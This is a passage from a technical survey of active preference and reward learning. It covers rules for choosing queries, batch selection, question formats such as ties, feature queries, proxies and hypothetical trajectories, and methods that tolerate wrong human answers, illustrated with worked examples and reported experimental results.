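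IDRL took about 40 hours of computation on these tasks, compared with two to three hours for the other rules. Updating the policies only once reduced this to about 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the four-legged one.

IDRL's advantage was smaller in other tests. In a driving task with a simple weighted-sum reward, it was only slightly better than ordinary information gain. On eight standard movement tasks, with neural networks and 1,400 comparisons per task, IDRL learned faster on average but did worse than random choice on a few. Lindner and colleagues also warn that a reward learned this way for one environment may not transfer well to others, because the program deliberately leaves everything else uncertain.

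### Learning the reward up to similar behaviour

Ellis and colleagues let the designer specify what the learned reward has to get right. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how alike two candidates are for the intended purpose. The program then asks the question after which two candidates drawn from the belief would, on average, be most alike:

score = Σ over answers of E[P(answer | w) × P(answer | w′) × f(w, w′)] / E[P(answer | w)]

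The averages in this formula use the current belief, so the program can reuse the same samples for every query instead of drawing new ones for each possible answer.

In the example with eight candidates, suppose the two that favour "first" in query B lead to one behaviour and the other six lead to another. Let f be 1 for two candidates with the same behaviour and 0 otherwise. Before any question, two candidates drawn at random have a 62.5% chance of leading to the same behaviour. Asking B raises this chance to 98%, while asking A leaves it at 62.5% if A splits both groups in half. After B, a program that chose questions by information gain would still ask A to gain another 0.53 bits, although the answer would make no difference to the behaviour.

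Ellis and colleagues tried three measures of how similar two rewards are: whether they predict the same answers, how similarly they rank trajectories, and EPIC, the distance that ignores shaping and scale. They computed these for the environment where the reward would be applied, not the one where the person answered questions. Information gain about the weights does not account for the difference between the two environments.

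They ran three experiments with simulated answerers, whose answers agreed with the true reward about 95% of the time:

- In an artificial task with 15 features, ten of the features had a different distribution in the new environment.
- A simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon to feed a patient. The questions showed one model of arm, and the reward then had to work for another.
- A program learned 50 randomly generated views of good writing from comments on a veterinary forum, then had to judge comments on a philosophy forum.

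The new rule did better than information gain in all three, and Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85%. In the writing task, however, the version designed to predict answers also ranked comments better than the version designed to rank them, so matching the measure to the goal doesn't guarantee the best result. The researchers suggest this may be because questions are chosen one at a time.

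The rule requires more computation than information gain because it sums over pairs of samples. With 100 samples, each query needs a sum over 10,000 pairs instead of 100 predictions. The program must also be able to sample from its belief, and Ellis and colleagues leave the rule's use with large neural networks to future work. Ordinary information gain is a special case of their formula, with the logarithm of the updated belief in place of f.

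### Why programs look only one question ahead

All these rules choose the question that looks best now, without planning the ones after it. Planning even two questions ahead takes a lot of computation. With a pool of 500,000 queries, the program would have to evaluate 5 × 10¹¹ combinations of a first question, one of its two answers, and a second question. Each further question multiplies this by a million.

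Choosing one question at a time can still have a performance guarantee if the questions have diminishing returns. A measure of progress is *submodular* if adding a question to a set of questions never helps more than adding it to a subset of them. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the guarantee needs a stronger condition called *adaptive submodularity*. This requires that a question's expected benefit never increase as the program receives more answers, whatever those answers are.

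Volume removal meets this condition. With the same number of questions, choosing one at a time removes at least 63% as much volume as the best possible adaptive plan. To remove a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that plan removes, the program needs at most ln(1/ε) times as many questions, so reaching 90% takes up to 2.3 times as many. But the guarantee covers only volume, and a question can remove volume without adding knowledge. For example, asking query C ten times removes 99.9% of the volume and leaves the belief unchanged.

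The sources disagree about whether information gain has a guarantee. Asking Easy Questions gives it the same guarantee as volume removal, stated in terms of information, whereas Ellis and colleagues state that no guarantee is known. They seem to differ because the 2019 proof relies on information gain being submodular for a set of questions, which doesn't make it adaptively submodular.

Suppose, for example, that candidate X has a probability of 98%, and Y and Z have 1% each. A question that separates Z from the other two, with error-free answers, provides only 0.08 bits. If an earlier answer rules out X, the same question provides 1 bit. The stronger condition forbids this increase. Ellis and colleagues' own rule has a guarantee only for similarity measures that meet the condition, and they note that the usual scoring rules in this field don't.

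### Choosing a batch without near-duplicates

The eight-candidate example shows how little a near-copy of a question adds to a batch. Asking B twice gives 0.79 bits in total, hardly more than asking it once. Asking B and A gives 1.27 bits, even though A scores lower than B.

Ideally, the program would compute the joint information of every possible batch. But there are about 10⁵⁰ ways to choose ten queries from 500,000. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore first keep the 200 queries with the highest individual scores. They treat queries with similar feature differences ψ as similar questions. They then compare three ways of picking a varied batch of ten:

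- **Medoids.** The program sorts the 200 queries into ten clusters and picks the most central query of each.
- **Boundary medoids.** It first discards all queries except those on the outer boundary of the set, then clusters the rest. This usually puts the chosen queries further apart.
- **Successive elimination.** It finds the two queries that are closest together, removes the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten are left.

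Successive elimination uses the scores throughout, whereas the medoid methods use them only to select the first 200. Because it always keeps the question with the highest score, it is guaranteed to remove at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that the best adaptive plan would, after at most b × ln(1/ε) times as many questions, where b is the batch size. For batches of ten and a target of 90%, that is 23 times as many. The proof is very pessimistic because it assumes that the other nine questions in each batch contribute nothing.

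Queries with ψ and −ψ look very different but are the same question, so implementations of these methods should treat them as identical when measuring distances.

### Choosing responses for language models to learn from

A language model's trajectories are its responses to prompts, and the program usually chooses from responses that already exist. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 open-weight models from 12 families that each respond to every prompt, which gives 435 possible pairs of responses per prompt. An ensemble of small neural networks on top of a frozen language model estimates each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. A selection rule picks one pair, a judge decides which response is better, and the program retrains the ensemble after each batch of prompts.

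The judge in these experiments was another language model, which rated each response for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions. The results therefore concern learning from a consistent artificial judge, not from people.

Melikidze and colleagues compared nine selection rules. Four didn't use the estimated rewards:

- Random choice.
- The original UltraFeedback rule, which has the judge rate four random responses and pairs the best with one of the other three.
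- MaxMin, which has the judge rate all 30 and pairs the best with the worst.
- DeltaQwen, which always pairs a large Qwen model's response with a small one's and assumes that the large model's is better.

Three rules came from research on dueling bandits, the problem of finding good options through pairwise comparisons. InfoMax, a kind of disagreement rule, picks the pair with the widest range of plausible answer probabilities. DTS draws two reward functions from the belief and compares the best response under each. MaxMinLCB picks a response that looks strong even on pessimistic estimates, then the rival most likely to beat it on optimistic estimates.

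The last two rules are new and are designed to select pairs of responses that differ widely in quality. DRTS also draws two reward functions, but pairs the best response under one with the worst under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response could most plausibly beat the other by a wide margin.

To compare the rules, the researchers trained a reward model on the dataset each rule produced and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on each dataset, using direct preference optimisation, and averaged its scores on four benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general helpfulness. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, which scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2 and averaged 0.506 on the other four.

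| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | Reward model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | +0.287 | +0.036 |
| MaxMin | 30 | +0.318 | +0.111 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | +0.100 | +0.137 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| DTS | 2 | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +0.230 | +0.016 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.339 | +0.120 |

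Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.02 for the reward model or 0.008 for the fine-tuned model. By that standard, random choice did as well as InfoMax for the reward model and clearly better than DTS and MaxMinLCB. For the fine-tuned model, random choice beat all three. DTS and MaxMinLCB were good at finding strong responses, but they compared one strong response with another, and the language model learned little from such small contrasts.

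DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random choice on both measures. With either rule, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 comparisons chosen at random or by the dueling-bandit rules. The reduction was smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the original full dataset. Random choice did much better with two other fine-tuning methods, provided the dataset was large. DRTS and DeltaUCB reduce only the number of judgements, since all 30 models still have to respond to every prompt.

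Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from a different goal. They have a fixed pool of response pairs and want to predict the preferred response in every one. For each pair, their program estimates the difference in reward and a margin of error. It then scores the pair by its *remaining uncertainty*:

remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated difference|

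Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 2.0 with a margin of error of 1.5, and another has an estimated difference of 0.3 with a margin of 0.8. The first estimate is less precise, but the difference is almost certainly positive, so the first pair's score is −0.5. The second difference could be positive or negative, and that pair's score is 0.5. The program therefore asks about the second pair, whereas a rule based only on the margin of error would select the first.

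Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can require far fewer answers than a rule that reduces the largest margin of error. In their example, d pairs have nothing in common. All but one have a clear difference in reward of 1, and the last has a small difference ε. Reducing the largest margin of error means continuing to ask about every pair, so the number of answers grows as d/ε². Under their rule, questions about the clear pairs stop early, so the number grows as d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the two expressions equal 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

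This advice to concentrate on close pairs suits Zhao and Jun's program, which has to get every pair in the pool right, because the close pairs are the last to be settled. DRTS and DeltaUCB look for large differences instead, and they succeed because Melikidze and colleagues' program needs only one useful comparison per prompt and can ignore the other 434 pairs. A large difference gives that program a cleaner training signal.

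Zhao and Jun tested their rule on Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless responses. They kept a small language model frozen and learned only a weighted sum of its features, asking for 50 labels at a time and averaging over 50 runs. Their rule predicted held-out preferences better than five alternatives, including random choice. Uncertainty sampling, which selects the pairs with the smallest estimated difference, improved slowly at first but ended up about as accurate as their rule. D-optimal design, a classical method that reduces overall uncertainty about the weights, did well early on but then improved little.

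In a second test, the learned reward was used to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the choices. Zhao and Jun's rule did better than every alternative, but some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

They also tested a more elaborate version of their method on 100 artificial pairs, 60 with large differences in reward and 40 with very small ones. They measured the share of pairs whose estimated difference exceeded its margin of error. Their method did best after about 10,000 answers and again after 20,000. Uncertainty sampling did significantly worse than every other rule, including random choice. Most of its questions were about the 40 close pairs, which all depended on nearly the same combination of features, so the answers gave too little information about the other features to settle many of the easy pairs.

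## Choosing the form of the question

Asking which of two trajectories is better yields at most one bit of information per answer. Other questions can yield more, but they often take longer to answer or require the person to think about features and rewards as well as behaviour.

### Bits and seconds

The information gained from an answer, in bits, is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers, and is usually far lower. The table compares five forms of question on the coffee task, where the original four candidates each have a 25% probability.

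| Question | Possible answers | Most bits | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of paths A and B is better? | 2 | 1 | 0.16 |
| The same, with "about equal" allowed | 3 | 1.58 | 0.20 |
| Which of A, B, C and D is best? | 4 | 2 | 0.17 |
| Rank A, B, C and D | 24 | 4.58 | 0.43 |
| Which of A and B is better, and which feature mattered most? | 6 | 2.58 | 0.29 |

Each form needs its own answer model. For a choice among several paths, the Bradley-Terry formula gets more terms:

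P(person picks A) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C)) + exp(R(D))]

The usual model of a ranking is a series of such choices: first the best path, then the best of those left, and so on.

Picking the best of four paths is hardly more informative here than comparing A with B, although the person has to watch twice as many. Asking two separate questions, A against B and C against D, uses the same four paths and provides 0.31 bits of information.

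In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long people take to answer richer questions. Their program learned to tell positive words from negative ones. They timed crowdworkers on three kinds of question, then used simulated answerers to find how many answers the program needed to reach 75% accuracy. The last column multiplies the time per answer by the number of answers needed.

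| Question | Most bits | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or most negative of four words, and label it | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark the last positive one | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed the fewest answers, but picking one word took slightly less time overall. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the question expected to give the most bits of information per second, or per unit of whatever resource matters. With this rule, learning took over 57% less time than with labels alone.

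These times may not carry over to robots. People can read four words at a glance, but they have to watch each trajectory. If watching takes up most of the time, four ten-second clips take 40 seconds and a pair takes 20, so picking the best of four has the same ceiling per second as a comparison. Ranking all four has more than twice that ceiling, before counting the time spent sorting. A designer can check this by timing a few people on each form.

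### Allowing "about equal"

Some pairs are too close to call, and a person who has to choose anyway gives a nearly random answer. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* uses a model with a smallest noticeable difference, δ:

P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ − (R(A) − R(B)))]

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

The formula for P(B) is the same with A and B swapped. If δ is 0, nobody answers "about equal" and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. If δ is 1, people answer "about equal" 46% of the time when the rewards are equal, 30% when they differ by 1.5, and 4% when they differ by 4.

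In simulations, the "about equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning. Choosing it is also informative, because it suggests that the person's gains and losses between the two paths roughly cancel out. When the researchers discarded every "about equal" answer, learning slowed down on three of four tasks and hardly changed on the fourth. The option still helped when δ varied between simulated people and the program had to learn it along with the weights.

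The tests with real people didn't offer an "about equal" option, so they don't show whether people use it as the model assumes. Someone might press it out of boredom, or because they find the two options incomparable, which is different from finding them about equal. Bıyık also studies scaled comparisons, which allow finer-grained answers than a plain choice.

### Asking which feature mattered

If someone prefers path B to path A, the program learns only that B's advantages outweigh its disadvantages. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, add a second question: which feature was most responsible for the choice? Their answer model is:

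P(person names feature f) ∝ exp(β × w_f × |difference in feature f|)

where β says how reliably people name the right feature. With β at 1, the "person first" candidate predicts that someone comparing A and B will name the clearance from the person 74% of the time, the clearance from the laptop 16% and the cup 10%. In the coffee example, this second question raises the information gain from 0.16 to 0.29 bits.

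People can also answer "I don't know", in which case the program uses only the comparison. The program treats this answer as likely when all the features contribute about equally, so it tends to avoid such questions.

Basu and colleagues tested the method on a driving task with seven features, 20 different true rewards and up to 40 questions. With error-free simulated answers, asking about features gave the true reward a significantly higher probability and led to lower regret. In a small pilot with people, the comparisons also became more reliable. The fitted consistency rose from 1.6 to 5.65, so for a reward difference of 1, the chance of a correct answer rose from 83% to over 99%. The feature question may not explain all of this improvement, because the program also chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to judge. In a later study, people preferred the driving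 style learned with feature questions and reported a better experience of training the car.

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also uses what people leave out. Suppose someone prefers a heavy red mushroom to a light green one and mentions only the colour. The program treats weight as irrelevant to this choice, swaps the two weights, and adds a made-up answer in which a light red mushroom beats a heavy green one. In the full method, the person also says which value of each feature they prefer.

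In simulations with six mushroom features, this method learned accurate rewards from fewer examples than comparisons alone, especially when few features mattered. But people may leave out a feature that matters a little, and the made-up answers would then push its weight towards zero.

Peng and colleagues also tested three forms on 36 people, 12 per form, who each answered 30 questions. The full method again learned fastest. Its users did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration, or take significantly longer, than people who only compared mushrooms. People who judged every feature but gave no description did report more difficulty and frustration, and took longer. This is odd, because the full method asks for the same judgements plus a description. With 12 people per group, the study is weak evidence that the extra questions add no difficulty, frustration or time. The participants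 also applied reward functions that the researchers gave them, which may be easier than explaining their own tastes.

### Choosing among reward functions

A designer who is used to writing rewards can answer questions about rewards directly. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is writing a reward for a program that buys her flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first penalises only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight. She then adds a penalty for stopovers, and it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. Alice stops there, without noticing that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and the next time the program buys one.

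An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats Alice's reward as a *proxy*: a reward that leads to good behaviour in the situations she tested, but may be wrong elsewhere. It keeps every true reward under which that behaviour would be good. This makes the program suitably uncertain about overnight flights, but can't tell it what Alice thinks of them. The active version finds out by offering her a few proxies at a time:

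1. Before the session, the program draws a pool of proxies and works out how it would behave under each one in the training environment.
2. It builds a small set of proxies, starting with a random one and repeatedly adding the one that raises the information gain most.
3. The designer looks at the resulting behaviours and picks the proxy that leads to the best one.
4. The program updates its belief about the true reward r by Bayes' rule, using this answer model:

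P(designer picks proxy w | r) = exp(β × r(behaviour under w)) / Σ exp(β × r(behaviour under w′))

where the sum runs over all the proxies w′ in the set. The program then repeats steps 2 to 4, and finally plans with the average of the remaining rewards.

The designer's choice between proxies is evidence about which behaviour they prefer, so it can be informative even if all the proxies are wrong. In the coffee example, a proxy that counts only the laptop makes the robot take path A, and one that counts only the person makes it take path D. Choosing the second proxy shows that the designer prefers D to A, but it doesn't imply that the cup, which that proxy ignores, is unimportant.

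Small sets of proxies make it possible to compare flawed behaviours. If Alice can choose from every possible proxy, she picks one that leads to the $7 flight, which doesn't show how she ranks the others. If the program offers her only two, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight, her choice shows whether avoiding an overnight flight is worth an extra $2 to her.

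Mindermann and colleagues also describe *feature queries*, in which the designer sets one or a few weights and the program fixes the rest. For example, she could move a slider for the overnight penalty and watch the chosen flight change. When calculating the information gain, the program treats a single free weight as having nine possible values, so one answer can carry up to 3.2 bits. The program chooses which weights to leave free and sets the others to the values that make the answer most informative.

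The experiments used two tasks. One was to choose among 100 flights with 20 features each. The other was to move around a ten-by-ten grid with 20 objects, approaching hot ones and avoiding cold ones. There were usually a million candidate rewards, and the program asked 20 questions. The researchers then measured its regret in 100 new environments:

- **Small sets.** In a test with 10,000 candidates, small sets of random proxies led to lower regret than the full set after as few as five questions. The full set was better at first, because it immediately reveals the best behaviour in the training environment.
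- **Active choice.** Choosing five proxies by information gain clearly beat choosing them at random. A pool of 100 proxies contains 75 million sets of five. Building the set one proxy at a time takes at most about 500 calculations, and it did as well as searching 10,000 random sets.
- **Feature queries.** These worked well even with one free weight. It helped to choose which weight to leave free and also to optimise the fixed ones, though the first step alone gave good results.
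- **Complicated true rewards.** The program could learn a reward that depended on products of features, although the designer only saw weighted sums. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum too, it became confident and performed badly.

A simulated designer gave all the answers, and the program knew exactly how reliable she was. Larger sets of proxies reduced regret, but only because the simulation assumed that people choose as carefully among many as among few. The method also can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment.

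### Asking about behaviour that never happened

A program that only asks about behaviour it has already produced will rarely ask about unusual situations. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a train driver can let the train continue or divert it to another track. Someone who wants to minimise deaths and someone who refuses to actively cause harm will agree whenever one of the tracks is empty, or when the current track has fewer people on it. They choose differently only in the rare case where there are people on both tracks and more of them on the current one, so the program can only tell which of the two it is learning from by asking about that case.

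Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), invents such cases. It first learns from recorded behaviour how the environment responds to actions and which states are realistic. It then searches for a trajectory τ to show the person:

query = the τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) says how realistic the trajectory is, λ sets how much realism counts, and J(τ) is a measure of usefulness. The program makes one trajectory for each of four measures:

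- **High uncertainty.** An ensemble of reward networks disagrees about the trajectory.
- **High predicted reward.** If the person considers the behaviour bad, the program has found a mistake that it would otherwise have exploited.
- **Low predicted reward.** This provides examples of dangerous behaviour, which ordinary data often lack.
- **Novelty.** The trajectory is unlike those the person has already judged.

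The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the program retrains its networks. This repeats until the person is satisfied with how the program rates good and bad behaviour.

A program can ask people about invented behaviour, so a robot doesn't have to drive into a wall to learn whether they think that would be bad. The program needs to see people reject bad behaviour, because rewards learned only from acceptable behaviour tend to overrate what people would reject. Merker and colleagues showed their participants simulated trajectories for this reason, since a real arm would need a safety filter to block unacceptable behaviour. The program may still visit unsafe states while it learns how the environment works, but it can reuse that knowledge for many tasks, or learn it from safe demonstrations and records of past failures.

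Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated answerers. In one task, the program learned in one corner of a map and then had to start from the opposite corner, next to a trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Programs that asked only about real behaviour in the first corner never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The test favoured ReQueST, because the other programs had almost no chance of finding the trap. ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game where the starting conditions didn't change, mainly because its questions were more varied.

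Low values of λ, the realism setting, worked best on the map, but the racing game needed the highest value. Too little realism can produce scenes that the person can't interpret.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) applied the method in a 3D environment with feedback from people. Training involved about a tenth as much unsafe behaviour as reinforcement learning typically requires. The method depends on people being able to recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe states.

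### Starting from a demonstration

DemPref, the method in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, starts from demonstrations and refines the belief with comparisons. Its starting belief is:

starting belief(w) ∝ prior(w) × exp(β × w · Φ)

where Φ is the sum of the demonstrations' features and β says how far to trust them. The researchers set β to only 0.02 in most experiments, which allows for clumsy demonstrations.

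If the program chooses questions by information gain, asking for demonstrations first provably provides at least as much information as asking for them last. A demonstration is equally informative at either point, but the program can choose better questions once it has one. In simulations, the difference was small but consistent.

The table shows how many comparisons the program needed to learn the weights equally well in three simulated tasks:

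| Task | With one demonstration | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a Fetch robot arm | 10 | 20 |

More demonstrations didn't always help. Three were better than one for the spacecraft and, early on, for driving. For the robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three were worse than one because they made the program assign more probability to the wrong weights.

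Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch arm in two ways, with five demonstrations and with one demonstration plus 15 comparisons. They judged that the arm did the task better when trained with comparisons, and they preferred that method (p < 0.05 for both). With demonstrations alone, the program often gave too much weight to avoiding an obstacle. When the obstacle was closer to the robot in the test, the arm sometimes didn't reach for its goal. But people did not find the comparisons significantly easier, and several complained of waiting about 45 seconds for each question. This version still chose its questions by volume removal, and one person found them hard to interpret.

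### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

DemPref treats a demonstration as equally reliable for every feature. Merker and colleagues instead sort the features into three groups before asking any questions. A feature is *well taught* if the demonstrations handle it consistently, *underspecified* if it matters but the teacher neglected it, and *irrelevant* if it has no bearing on the task.

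The sorting method comes from their earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). If the distance from the laptop stays about the same across demonstrations but the distance from the person varies widely, the teacher probably attended only to the laptop. Wide variation could also mean the teacher doesn't care about that feature, so the program asks a language model ten times whether a typical person would consider it necessary for the task. If most answers are no, the program treats the feature as irrelevant. This method could misjudge a teacher with unusual concerns.

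The program then fits a Gaussian to the belief from the demonstrations and rebuilds it group by group:

prior(w) ∝ exp[−½ (w − m)ᵀ Λ (w − m)]

where m holds the expected weights and Λ their precisions. A precision is one divided by the variance, so a high precision means a confident belief.

| Group | Expected weight | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | As learned from the demonstrations | As learned from the demonstrations |
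| Underspecified | 0 | 0, so the prior favours no value |
| Irrelevant | 0 | c × the median precision of the well-taught features |

Here c is the share of the language model's answers that called the feature irrelevant. The program also removes any links between weights in different groups.

Suppose the weights estimated from the demonstrations are 0.6 for the laptop, −0.1 for the person and 0.2 for an apple on the table, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The program keeps the estimate for the laptop and discards the one for the person. If nine of the ten answers are that the apple is irrelevant, its weight becomes 0 with a standard deviation of 0.11. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is about the person, so choosing questions by information gain automatically produces paths that differ in their distance from the person.

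The program can also tell the person that it is uncertain about this distance and ask them to focus on it. It then assumes that the other features do not affect the answer.

Merker and colleagues simulated two tasks, carrying coffee past a laptop and carrying a sharp utensil past a stove. Each scene had four features that mattered and four distracting objects. The program started with ten simulated demonstrations that neglected one or two features. It then chose questions from a bank of trajectories, and the researchers measured the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest.

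The average gains mentioned earlier are relative to a program that kept the whole belief from the demonstrations. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove task, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance from the person and where the utensil pointed. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features. When the program wrongly classed a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discarded good evidence and started with a worse belief.

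In these simulations, explanations could make performance worse. With one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The program limits the length of the weight vector to 1, so if the weight on the person grows to 0.9, the weight on the laptop can be at most 0.44, even though no answer concerned the laptop. The answers also gave no information about how to balance the two features.

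The researchers tested both ideas on 12 people using the coffee task. Each person tried the old prior and the rebuilt prior, both with and without an explanation. For each of these four combinations, they answered ten questions about a robot that had neglected the laptop and ten about one that had neglected the person. The researchers told them what the robot should achieve and showed them three good trajectories.

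Both the rebuilt prior and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each). Each worked about equally well alone, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). The participants' own ratings told a more mixed story:

| Measure | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|
| Ease of answering | Better (p = 0.002) |
| Understanding what the question was for | Better (p = 0.026) |
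| Feeling that the questions covered what mattered | No significant difference (p = 0.113) |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | About 17 with an explanation, 25 without (p = 0.002) |
| Overall ranking of the four versions | No significant difference (p = 0.231) |

Some people liked knowing what to look for, while others wanted to balance the features themselves. The study shows that the method works when the program is given the features neglected in the demonstrations. It doesn't test the sorting of features into groups, because the researchers supplied the correct groups. All the demonstrations came from one simulated teacher.

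Merker and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a cat in it. When the demonstrations did not account for the cat, the arm still moved the knife closer to the cat after ten questions with the standard method, but with the rebuilt prior, the arm kept the knife away. When the demonstrations failed to account only for the direction of the blade, all the methods did about equally well, because the bank contained many trajectories with different blade directions.

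### Which form to use

A program can mix these forms in one session, since each form has its own answer model but every answer updates the same belief. It can compare the forms by information gain per second of the person's time. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each case.

| Situation | Form | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users judging videos or robot movements | Pairs, with "about equal" allowed | People may use "about equal" to avoid thinking |
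| Options that people can take in at a glance | Picking one of several, or ranking a few | Sorting can take longer than the extra bits are worth |
| A few features that people can name | Pairs, plus the feature that mattered most | People may leave out features that matter less |
| A designer who understands rewards, and a task where planning is fast | Choosing among proxies, or setting one weight | Nobody in the original study tested it on people |
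| Dangerous or rare situations | Invented behaviour | Unrealistic scenes, or an inaccurate model of the environment |
| A person who can give a decent demonstration | One demonstration, then pairs | Poor demonstrations make the program confident in the wrong weights |
| Demonstrations that neglected something important | A rebuilt prior, with explanations for the first few questions only | Sorting a feature into the wrong group |

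## Allowing for wrong answers and a missing true reward

To learn from the reply to any kind of question, the program needs a model of how people answer. The search can go wrong if the person makes a mistake, the model is inaccurate, no candidate matches what the person wants, or the question influences the answer.

### One mistake under strict elimination

Suppose the coffee robot deletes every candidate that disagrees with an answer, and "laptop first" is the true reward. The person should prefer path A to path B but, under the Bradley-Terry model, picks B 18% of the time. That answer would make the robot delete "laptop first", and no later answer could restore it. Even someone who errs on 10% of questions has a 94% chance of making at least one mistake in 27 answers, the number needed to search 10⁸ candidates.

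The mistake is also hard to notice, because later answers never rule out every remaining candidate. An active program asks only about pairs on which the remaining candidates disagree, so every answer leaves at least one of them. To catch the mistake, the program can occasionally ask a question on which all the remaining candidates agree. If one of them is right, the person should usually give the predicted answer. At an error rate of 10%, three or more of ten such answers would differ from the prediction only 7% of the time.

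### Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, still delete candidates, but only after looking at a whole batch of answers. Their candidates are neural networks, and each round has four steps:

1. The program finds 16 networks that are consistent with the earlier rounds.
2. It plans behaviour with the average of their rewards, divides the resulting trajectories into clips, and pairs the clips. It keeps a pair only if the networks are split, with at least five of the 16 on the smaller side.
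3. The person compares ten of these pairs.
4. Each candidate gets one vote for every answer it agrees with, and the program removes the candidates with too few votes.

The rule for the last step is:

keep candidate θ if V(θ) ≥ (1 − γ) × N, rounded down

Here V(θ) is the number of votes, N is the batch size, and γ is the largest share of false answers the designer will tolerate. If γ is 0, a candidate has to agree with all ten answers. If γ is 0.2, eight are enough, which Xie and colleagues call a conservative cut. Because there are too many possible networks to test one by one, the program replaces the votes with a smooth approximation and trains the 16 networks to satisfy every cut so far. It then discards those that fail the exact test and replaces them with slightly altered copies of those that pass.

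The true reward is never removed as long as no batch contains more wrong answers than γ allows, but a single batch over that limit can remove it. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, 32% of batches of ten will contain more than two wrong answers. A designer who expects random errors should therefore set γ well above the average error rate.

Xie and colleagues also limit the number of answers needed to predict a person's choices with an error rate of at most ε, with probability 1 − δ. It grows no faster than:

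ζ × [d × log ζ + log(log(1/ε)/δ)] × log(1/ε)

Here d measures how flexible the reward network is, and ζ measures how many questions nearly correct candidates can still disagree about. Lowering ε from 10% to 1% roughly doubles this bound, whereas the usual bound for randomly chosen questions grows at least tenfold. However, the proof applies only when all answers are correct. Conservative cuts remove fewer candidates per batch, so they probably require more questions. For a simulated walking robot, the researchers raised the number of questions from 800 to 1,200 when 20% of answers were wrong.

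They compared their method with a baseline that fits three networks using the Bradley-Terry model. A simulated answerer compared the clips, and the researchers reversed a random selection of its answers in each batch. Each cell gives the true reward earned by the new method, then by the baseline, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Planning with the true reward | No errors | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
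|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 149 | 138 / 143 | 137 / 101 | 131 / 52 | 111 / 43 |
| Walking | 473 | 459 / 444 | 441 / 421 | 447 / 402 | 417 / 277 |
| Humanoid standing up | 210 | 135 / 107 | 148 / 86 | 118 / 84 | 107 / 69 |

The new method's performance fell much less than the baseline's as errors increased. It also did better with a robot hand and a four-legged robot. In these tests γ equalled the actual error rate, which a designer wouldn't know. When 20% of the answers were wrong, setting γ to 0 made the walking robot perform much worse, but setting it to 30% did little harm, so it is safer to guess too high than too low.

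The baseline had a weakness that is easy to fix. The Bradley-Terry model treats a mistake on an obvious pair as almost impossible, but the researchers reversed answers regardless of how obvious they were. If the true rewards differ by 8, a single reversed answer makes the true candidate about 3,000 times less probable relative to a rival that predicts the opposite equally strongly. A designer can prevent this by adding a slip rate s to the answer model:

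P(A) = s + (1 − 2s) × Bradley-Terry probability of A

With s at 5%, the same mistake makes the true candidate only 19 times less probable, and a few correct answers can make up for it. The experiment doesn't show whether batch cutting would beat a baseline with this correction.

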